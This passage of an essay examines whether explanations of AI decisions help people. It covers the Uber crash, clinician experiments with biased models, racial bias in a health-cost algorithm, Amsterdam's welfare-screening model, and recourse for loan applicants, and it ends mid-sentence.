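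Martens and colleagues imagine a manufacturer that blames a self-driving car's crash on the road or on human error and leaves out the car's delayed braking. Such an explanation can be correct but incomplete. In Tempe, a statement that blamed only the operator would have matched the probable cause the NTSB named, her failure to watch the road and the driving system. But the agency also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

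After the crash, Uber revised its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The new software no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also kept Volvo's braking system on and put a second operator back in the car.

When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking early enough to avoid her. Because the new version differed in several ways, the simulation doesn't show how much the correct classification contributed by itself. Both companies' simulations kept the woman's movements close to what the sensors had recorded and changed the car's software. A typical counterfactual explanation keeps the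 software fixed and changes the input. It might have shown that the car would have braked for someone who crossed elsewhere, but not that it would have braked for this woman if Uber had designed the software differently.

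## Do people decide better when they are shown an explanation?

Uber relied on the operator in its car to catch the software's mistakes. Hospitals and lenders often have a person review a model's output before a decision for the same reason, and they may give that person an explanation of the output to make mistakes easier to spot. The explanation helps only if the person draws the right conclusion from it, so researchers have run experiments to test whether people do.

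### A biased model in the hospital

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

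Two vignettes without AI gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. In six more, the clinicians saw a model's predictions. Three of these used a standard model and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. The table gives the change from the baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

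| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Adding heatmaps to the biased model's predictions improved the clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the improvement may be due to chance. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without any AI.

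The heatmaps did contain a clue that the model was unreliable. In an example from the University of Michigan, the heatmap highlighted bone density, a sign of age that is irrelevant to pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have. Noticing the problem would have given clinicians a reason to ignore the model, but they would still have had to find the right diagnosis themselves.

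Half of the AI-assisted vignettes used a biased model, which is presumably far more than a hospital would tolerate. If q is the share of cases with biased advice, then on these estimates AI with heatmaps improves average accuracy when

4.4 · (1 − q) > 9.1 · q

This holds when q is below about 33% with heatmaps, or below about 20% without them. Both figures are rough because the effect of the heatmaps is uncertain.

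Vignettes allow researchers to test hundreds of clinicians on a faulty model without endangering patients, but they differ from hospital work. The clinicians can't examine the patient or order another test. They use the model only a few times, so they have little chance to learn when it fails. They may be less careful because no patient will suffer from a mistake, or more careful because they are less tired and busy than on a ward. Heatmaps could therefore have a larger or smaller effect in practice than in the experiment.

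### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

An explanation can change how much a person trusts a model, how often they agree with it, and how often they decide correctly. One of these can rise while another falls.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications, and the model is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. The officer can accept or reverse each output, and reversing a wrong one produces the right decision. An explanation could have this effect:

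| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Agreement with the model | 70% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 74% |

With the explanation, the officer makes more correct decisions but catches only two of the model's mistakes instead of ten. If the lender employs the officer to catch mistakes, the explanation has made the officer worse at the job. The model alone would have been right 80% of the time.

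In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured all three outcomes. They define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, namely how far the model influences a person's answer. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation showed similar parts of images from the training data. The researchers had built the model to produce this explanation, so the explanation was not post hoc.

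| Measure | Alone | With the model's estimate | With the explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own estimate, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm", from 1 to 5 | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

Appropriate reliance means relying on the model when it is more accurate than the person and not when it is less accurate. Of the changes between the last two columns, only the small rise in confidence was statistically significant. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by always accepting its estimate.

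Participants varied widely around these averages. When explanations were shown, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest average benefit. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to the final improvement.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) found that the type of explanation changed physicians' diagnostic performance and their trust in AI even when they were unaware of it. The 220 participants read chest X-rays with AI advice (Health Imaging, *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*). Some explanations pointed to an area of the X-ray, and others compared it with images from earlier examinations. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, said in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences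 Diagnostic Decisions* that physicians tended to trust the AI more quickly when the explanation pointed to an area, whether or not the AI was right.

Explanations can help by reducing trust. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, mentions explanations of incorrect advice that reduced clinicians' trust and so may have made them less likely to follow the advice. A hospital that judges explanations by how much staff trust the model would count this loss of trust as a failure.

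### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Haag measured the effect as the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by how much accuracy typically varies between people.

People given AI predictions with explanations outperformed people given no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). But they outperformed people given only the predictions by just 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that the average person with an explanation does better than about 54% of people given only the predictions, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

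Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. The effect did not differ significantly between feature attributions (0.11), examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02).

Recent studies of individual tasks also found that most of the benefit came from the prediction. In one experiment in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when SmoothGrad maps were added, but the gain from adding the maps was not significant. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar pattern in a visual reasoning task. Showing the model's probabilities gave the highest accuracy, but no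 additional form of support was significantly better than the others.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that such experiments rarely let people learn. They re-analysed 74 studies collected by Vaccaro and colleagues, most of which gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right. They compared each human–AI team with the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people received explanations without feedback, the team did worse by 0.31, with an interval of −0.48 to −0.11. When they received explanations and feedback, the team did better by 0.30, but the interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero.

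This result is promising, but only 24 of the 370 measured effects involved both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Feedback may also be hard to provide. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid the loan, so its officers can't learn from that decision whether the model was right.

### Why a correct explanation may not help

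Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the model's answer, and that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to this. For example, the loan applicant's Shapley values are faithful to the model, but a loan officer can't tell from them whether the applicant would default.

Fok and Weld's review lists 29 combinations of task and explanation, including predictions of reoffending, income and apartment prices. In five, the explanation clearly helped the human-AI team outperform both the human and the AI alone. In another three, the team beat both, but it also did so without an explanation, when people saw only the AI's predictions and confidence scores. According to Fok and Weld, the explanation let people check the answer in all five of the clear cases, which included mazes and trivia questions.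 The pattern is striking, but they decided which explanations allowed checking after the studies' results were available.

People may also treat an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. Fok and Weld cite studies in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust, in one case regardless of its quality. Martens and colleagues warn that a doctor may follow flawed advice because the explanation fits the doctor's own view of the case. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations with correct content misled people into accepting an AI's wrong answer. For example, an explanation might correctly describe a shadow on an X-ray even though the AI's diagnosis is wrong. But explanations did not increase trust among the clinicians in Nicolson's study.

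Sometimes checking an explanation takes too much effort. If a model is wrong with probability p and a mistake costs L, a check that finds every mistake is worth its cost c only when

c < p · L

If the model is wrong 20% of the time, checking its output is worthwhile only when the burden of checking is less than a fifth of the harm from a mistake. An officer who must reread a whole file to assess an explanation may reasonably accept the output without checking it.

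### When an answer is cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this cost-benefit argument with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

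In the first experiment, with 340 participants, the highlighted path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which were hard to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance and increased accuracy. The researchers also wrote the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which took more work to check. With the list, over-reliance was higher than with the highlighted path and about the same as with no explanation. If participants had treated the list as a sign of competence, over-reliance might have been higher than with no explanation.

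In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Larger bonuses for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, as expected, since a mistake then costs more money.

These results show that explanations can help people catch errors, but the conditions were favourable. Participants practised with feedback beforehand, and a path through a wall is plainly invalid. Nothing in a list of Shapley values makes an error this obvious. Even in a maze, an invalid path does not prove that the exit is wrong, since another path may lead there.

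Studies of tasks other than mazes have also found benefits. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training answered questions about radiology reports. Their majority answers were more often correct with explanations, even after the analysis accounted for whether the AI's prediction was right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also found a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice. Anything that persuades people to agree with correct advice will improve their accuracy, so the study can't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

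### Explanations for developers

Developers use explanations to find faults in a model, which is a different task from deciding about one patient or applicant. To study how well data scientists do this, Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 of them using explanation tools and surveyed another 197. One tool was SHAP, and the other trained generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, much as the loan formula does. The participants tended to over-trust both tools, according to a summary by Jude (2020), so neither technical training nor a readable model prevented over-trust.

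Experience may make people more careful. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 23 novice and expert data scientists. The novices used the tools out of curiosity, while the experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency. The study did not measure whether the experts' caution led them to find more faults.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that researchers should put more effort into verifying a model's outputs than into explaining them, but they accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging. They don't test whether the tools help with debugging. The experiments with planted cues partly support the claim, since attributions helped confirm a suspected visible cue but did little to reveal an unsuspected one.

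A developer also has more ways than a clinician to follow up a clue. If a heatmap highlights a patient's bones, the clinician has to diagnose that patient, often quickly, while a developer can collect X-rays of many older patients, compare the model's predictions with confirmed diagnoses, and retrain the model if it predicts pneumonia too often.

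## Can it explain how social conditions shaped the outcome and whom it harms?

The refused loan applicant could ask why the system turned her down or why she is a bad risk. Her missed payment explains the refusal, because the formula adds 3 points for it, but it may not explain why she is a bad risk. Suppose losing a job makes people both miss payments and default. Missed payments then predict defaults well, and a lender can make money by using them. If the applicant borrows from a friend to clear her missed payment, her score falls from 12 to 9 and she gets the loan, but she still has no job and is as likely to default as before.

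Martens and colleagues observe that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the two questions apart. Confusing them can mislead, because an attribution that is correct for the model may have the wrong sign as a description of the world. Suppose that the risk of default rises by one unit with each level of debt and depends on nothing else, and that every applicant's postcode band equals their debt level. A model that calculates 2 × debt − band then predicts the risk correctly for every real applicant. For someone with a debt level of 3, in a population with an average of 2, the interventional Shapley values are 2 for debt and −1 for the band. These values are faithful to the model, which does subtract the band. But a reader who took them as facts about borrowers would conclude that living in a higher band makes default less likely, when it has no effect.

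*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examines this way of reading SHAP and LIME in business research. Both methods are intended to explain a model, and the paper's question is whether their explanations can also reliably reveal properties of the process that generated the data. They can't in the postcode example, because a model that simply outputs the debt level makes the same predictions for every real applicant, but its Shapley values for this person are 1 for debt and 0 for the band. An attribution can still suggest a hypothesis about borrowers, but a researcher would have to test it another way.

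### Predicting cost instead of need

A model can predict its label accurately and still harm people if the label is the wrong one. Developers often train a model on a proxy label, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital.

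The algorithm took in a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical costs for the following year, and the hospital used the prediction as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider whether their patients above the 55th percentile would benefit.

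Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the score was calibrated, meaning that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race:

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs the next year, but the Black patients were in worse health. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

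Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and distrust of the health system. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care if their doctor was Black.

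To estimate how the gap in health affected selection, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation relied on how ill patients actually were in the year concerned, which a real model would have to predict. A more realistic estimate comes from three new models that the researchers trained in the same way on different labels. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

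| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The Black share nearly doubles between the first row and the last, even though each label is defensible and the resulting models differ only modestly in how well they find expensive or sick patients. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label "perhaps the single most important decision" in developing a prediction algorithm.

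The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health and cost, and kept the rest of the design. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors made the final decision on many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the ones with the worst predicted health had been chosen instead.

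### What one patient's explanation would contain

A simple invented formula can show what a patient would have learned from a faithful explanation:

predicted cost = 0.8 × last year's costs + $400 × number of chronic conditions

Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. One had medical costs of $8,000 last year. The other had costs of $6,200, because she couldn't take time off work for some of her appointments. Their predicted costs are $8,000 and $6,560. If the cut-off for extra care is $7,000, only the first patient gets it.

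Suppose also that the average patient had $5,000 in medical costs last year and one chronic condition, so the average prediction is $4,400. A faithful explanation for the second patient would be: "Your score is $2,160 above average. Your medical costs last year added $960, and your chronic conditions added $1,200."

All these numbers are correct, but her medical costs appear to count in favour of extra care because they were above the average for all patients. She can't tell that they were low for someone as ill as she is, or that this kept her below the cut-off. Missed appointments are not a feature, so they have no Shapley value. If the hospital called the model's output a "risk score" and left out the dollar signs, she might not find out that it was a prediction of cost.

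She also couldn't learn that the same thing happens more often to Black patients. The hospital could truthfully add that the algorithm did not use race, which might falsely reassure her.

A counterfactual would give her a better clue. If her costs last year had been $6,750, she would have reached the cut-off, which means the hospital would have offered her more care had it already spent $550 more on her. She might find that odd and ask why the hospital measures need by spending. It does so because the manufacturer chose spending as the label, and the counterfactual takes that choice as given.

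### Explaining an output by its social causes

Smart and Kasirzadeh propose adding "socio-structural" explanations, which explain a model's outputs by the model's place in a social structure. Their definition of structure, borrowed from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, covers institutional rules, everyday routines, the distribution of resources, and physical things such as roads and buildings, all of which affect people's options.

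Smart and Kasirzadeh explain that developers built the health-care algorithm for a system with longstanding racial inequities. Black patients had lower costs because of exclusion, poor access to care and underinvestment in their communities, so using cost as a proxy carried these inequities into the scores. They expect that an explanation of the model alone would highlight the cost feature without exposing this history.

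They also write that the algorithm interprets lower costs as lower needs. Strictly speaking, the algorithm only predicted costs, about equally well for both groups, and the people who built and used it treated costs as needs. Making the cost predictions more accurate would therefore not have fixed the problem.

A social condition explains an output if a different condition would have led to a different output. In the invented example, if the second patient had been able to take time off, her costs and her score would have been higher. But the gap of $1,801 is an average, so it doesn't establish why any particular patient's costs were low. Another Black patient with low costs may have had a mild form of each illness. A socio-structural explanation of one person's score is therefore a hypothesis until somebody looks into that person's history. Such an explanation is better supported when it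 is about a pattern across thousands of scores.

Smart and Kasirzadeh's own hiring example includes a case where the explanation is no longer about the output. They imagine a model that recommends men over women for senior posts at a technology company. SHAP attributes the difference between two candidates to their years of leadership experience, but auditors find other causes. One is that the model deducts 0.1 points for each year of a career gap. Among the women, 40% have gaps, which average 2.5 years, while 10% of the men have gaps averaging one year. The average deductions are

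women: 0.4 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.10

men: 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Career gaps therefore account for 0.09 points of the difference between the groups' average scores, which an auditor could confirm by removing the deduction and running the model again. It is plausible that women have longer gaps because society expects them to raise children, but testing this explanation would take career histories or interviews.

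The auditors also object that the model doesn't use candidates' locations, although childcare restricts many women to jobs near home. This omission may be a good reason to redesign the model, but it doesn't explain the scores. Since location is not an input, two candidates with identical records get the same score wherever they live. Location could affect a score only by changing the candidate's record, for example if a long commute kept her from taking an earlier job.

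Each link in a socio-structural explanation needs its own test, and the health-care case shows that such tests are possible. The explanation would have been wrong if equally ill Black and White patients had cost the same, but Black patients cost less. If the label had not been responsible, changing it would have made little difference. The trial that randomly assigned doctors supports one proposed cause of the lower spending. The wider claims about historical exclusion are harder to test, and the algorithm's records alone could not settle them.

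Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that these explanations require expertise in sociology and are not useful in every situation. Without tests, an auditor could tell a convincing social story about almost any output, much as a business researcher can read one into SHAP values.

### An interpretable model for welfare applications

Researchers found the health-care algorithm's bias only by comparing thousands of patients. Group differences are differences in rates or averages, so an explanation of a single case cannot show them, even if the model is completely readable. The city of Amsterdam learned this when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag could harm the applicant.

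Amsterdam chose an explainable algorithm, Smart Check, over more opaque ones, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI* by Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation that obtained the model and its code. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a readable curve for each feature. It had 15 features, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and it flagged scores above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, promised that the algorithm would show which data had led to a flag.

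The technical account, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, compares how the first version treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
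| Share flagged among people who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the second measure the model was harder on Dutch applicants, and by the others it was harder on non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the third measure, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The measures conflict because

share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

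If a model flags two groups at different rates, the groups cannot be equal on both the second and third measures unless the model makes no mistakes. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters, because the model's curves don't determine which one does.

The city then reweighted the training cases. Among applicants whom investigators had considered worth investigating, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among the other applicants. This removed most of the gap on the city's chosen measure.

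In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), the journalists' main account, adds that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not checked for.

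Accounts of the pilot's success differ. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. According to the project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The city had no current human results for comparison because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' initial screening during the pilot.

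A pilot of this size may also have been too small to show whether the model was biased. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. In November 2023 the responsible alderman stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination.

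### What the readable model left unresolved

Interpretability did help. The journalists could invent an applicant and see how the model would score them. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, could object to particular variables, such as age, which the city then removed.

But the curves described only how the model turned features into a score. Which people it wrongly flagged also depended on how those features varied among real applicants and on what investigators later found. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, which would explain why the model flagged too many people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, even though the whole model can be inspected.

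Smart Check's training labels were another problem. They came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect one group, the model could have learned to do the same. The training data were also unrepresentative, because more than half of the cases were labeled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits.

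The Participation Council's main objection would have applied even to a perfectly transparent model. In March 2022 it argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. An explanation of one applicant's score doesn't help answer the policy question of whether the city should screen every applicant to find those few.

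### How decisions become data

Training on past investigations can also make a mistaken suspicion permanent. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 applicants each, and 5% of applications in both contain serious errors. Caseworkers investigate 200 randomly chosen applicants in the first neighbourhood and 100 in the second, and find 10 errors in the first and 5 in the second. If the city treats these counts as a measure of risk and divides next year's 300 investigations in the same proportion, it will find about 10 and 5 again. The policy will seem justified every year, even though the neighbourhoods have the same error rate. If the city instead sends every investigator to the first neighbourhood, it will find about 15 errors there and none in the second.

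A model trained on the counts would add points for living in the first neighbourhood, and SHAP could report those points correctly. But the explanation would not show that the extra errors came from extra searching. Obermeyer and colleagues mention the same problem in policing, where recorded crime partly reflects how closely the police watch each group.

Counting errors per investigation would correct the mistake in this example, because both rates are 5%. This works only because the caseworkers chose people at random. Real caseworkers investigate people who seem suspicious, so the city can learn little about everyone else from their success rate. The city could investigate a small random sample of people regardless of their scores and use the results to check the model. The drawback is that most of the people in the sample will have done nothing wrong.

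The direction of feedback isn't always obvious. Enrolment in the health-care programme could raise spending on a patient's primary care and home help while preventing expensive emergencies. Next year's score is calculated from this year's costs, so the extra care could make the patient look more or less in need.

### Auditing groups and recording the label

A group audit compares a model's results with what happened to the people in each group. The auditor needs information that the model may never have used, such as race, and an outcome other than the model's own label. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health-care algorithms, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how well they predicted cost. An audit by race that also used cost as the outcome would have found little wrong.

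An auditor could use a record of the label to decide where to look. For the health-care algorithm, the record would include what the score predicts (spending), why the developers chose it, which alternatives they considered, and how many patients from each group each alternative would select. The table of three labels is close to such a record. A patient who received it with her own explanation could see that her score measured something other than her health.

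Such records need updating once results are available. The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check still includes the city's claim, made before the pilot's results, that the model treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, and the entry does list the model as out of use.

Privacy law can make group audits difficult, because the auditor needs sensitive data about individuals. Lighthouse Reports dealt with this by writing tests for the city to run on its own data, and the city returned only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The journalists still found a bias against parents that the city had not looked for.

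Testing more groups does not guarantee fairness to everyone. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Eight yes-or-no characteristics make 256 combinations, which would leave an average of about six applicants for each in a pilot of 1,600. An audit of that pilot could reveal a large bias against women but not one against a small group of them. It also could not establish whether the model had wrongly flagged a particular applicant, because that depends on the facts of her case.

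## Can the person affected use it to change or overturn the decision?

A group audit can show that a system is unfair without getting any one refused applicant a loan. An applicant can accept the refusal as correct and change her circumstances until the system approves her, which researchers call recourse. Or she can argue that the refusal was wrong and ask the lender to reverse it, which is contestation. Recourse depends on facts she can change, such as her debt, while contestation may depend on facts she can't change, such as her sex, or on a mistake in her file.

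### Advice that doesn't lead to a loan

A counterfactual explanation looks like advice. The applicant would have got the loan with a debt level of 2, which suggests that she should pay off some debt. Attributions are a worse guide, because when Bilodeau and colleagues used SHAP to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, it did little better than chance. Companies still rely on attributions. For example, American lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons, and they typically choose the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024).

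The features an explanation ranks highest may include none that the applicant can use to reverse the decision. When a credit model refused one applicant, SHAP's top four features included age, which the applicant could not change, and credit utilisation, which would not have reversed the refusal at any level. Only two features, one of them monthly income, could each have reversed the refusal alone, and neither was in the top four.

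Cheon and colleagues propose instead ranking features by responsiveness, the share of feasible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. The loan applicant's debt level could change from 3 to 0, 1, 2 or 4, and three of these four changes would get her the loan, so the responsiveness of debt is 3/4. For missed payments it is 1/3, because 0 would work but 2 and 3 would not. If only reductions count as feasible, both scores are 1, so the result depends heavily on which changes are included.

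Some people have no recourse. In an example with invented data, 30 of 40 people under 60 with large savings repaid their loans, but only 10 of 40 older people with large savings did. The most accurate model using age and savings refuses everyone aged 60 or over, however much they save. Cheon and colleagues suggest that a lender could withhold the explanation in such cases and notify the developers or a regulator. This would spare older applicants useless advice, but it would also hide from them that they were refused because of their age. The ten older savers who would have repaid had good reason to challenge the refusal.

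### Advice that stops working

Advice can also change a person's score without changing the risk, as when the applicant borrows from a friend to clear her missed payment. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that predicts who is a qualified software engineer from two features, a master's degree and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Studying for a degree teaches people software engineering, but GitHub activity is only a sign of skill, and tools can generate it automatically.

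If many rejected candidates follow advice to be more active on GitHub, activity will no longer predict skill, and the company's next model may give it no weight. The candidates who followed the advice will then fail again. Similarly, if many people borrow from friends to clear their missed payments, a clean record becomes weaker evidence of low risk, and retraining might change the loan formula from 3a + b² to a + b² + 2. The applicant would then score 11 without her missed payment, instead of the 9 given in the counterfactual, and the lender would refuse her again.

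König and colleagues simulated this with data on college grades. After retraining, the acceptance rate among people who had followed counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80%. The simulation shows that such advice can fail badly, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because the researchers deliberately made a sign of ability easier to change than a cause of it.

They propose recommending the least demanding action that is likely to make the person qualified. In all their experiments, retraining the model did not change the acceptance rate of people who followed this advice. But choosing the action requires causal knowledge that lenders and employers rarely have.

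Even advice to change a real cause can fail. In another of their examples, a company accepts anyone with at least an even chance of being qualified, and 55% of people with degrees are qualified. The people it rejects have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, and they tend to be worse at working independently. If they all get degrees, only about 18% of them become qualified. Once these new degree holders make up a fifth of the training data, only about 43% of all degree holders in the data are qualified, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

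### Why good advice has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that giving people useful advice can conflict with giving nearly identical explanations to applicants with nearly identical records. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points in a direction that would get the person the result she wants, whenever such a direction is within her reach. They call it robust if it changes continuously as the person's features change. Under mild assumptions about what people want, there is always some continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

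A model with one input x and output x² shows why. Suppose people want to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by up to 2. Someone at x = 3 has to increase x and someone at x = −3 has to decrease it, so a useful attribution is positive at 3 and negative at −3. If the attribution changes gradually between them, it must be zero somewhere. For it to be useful to everyone else, that zero must lie between −0.75 and 0.75. A person there could succeed by moving x either way, but an attribution of zero doesn't indicate a direction.

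One researcher's trouble getting his photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired a more practical example. In it, an automatic check squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and rejects the picture if the result is too small. If both are equally bright, making the background either darker or lighter would help, but the gradient is zero. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps that showed no useful change.

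Counterfactuals avoid this failure by changing abruptly, so two people with almost the same record, on either side of x = 0, can get opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues think useful advice should take priority over robustness. This seems right, since an abrupt change does little harm if both pieces of advice work. A lender could also list all the options. Usefulness and robustness don't conflict for every model. With the loan formula, if features can take any value, a record halfway between two approved records is always approved too, so the nearest counterfactual changes gradually.

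### When is a decision wrong?

Recourse puts the burden on the applicant even if the lender should have approved her in the first place. To work out when she has grounds for a challenge, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish three decisions:

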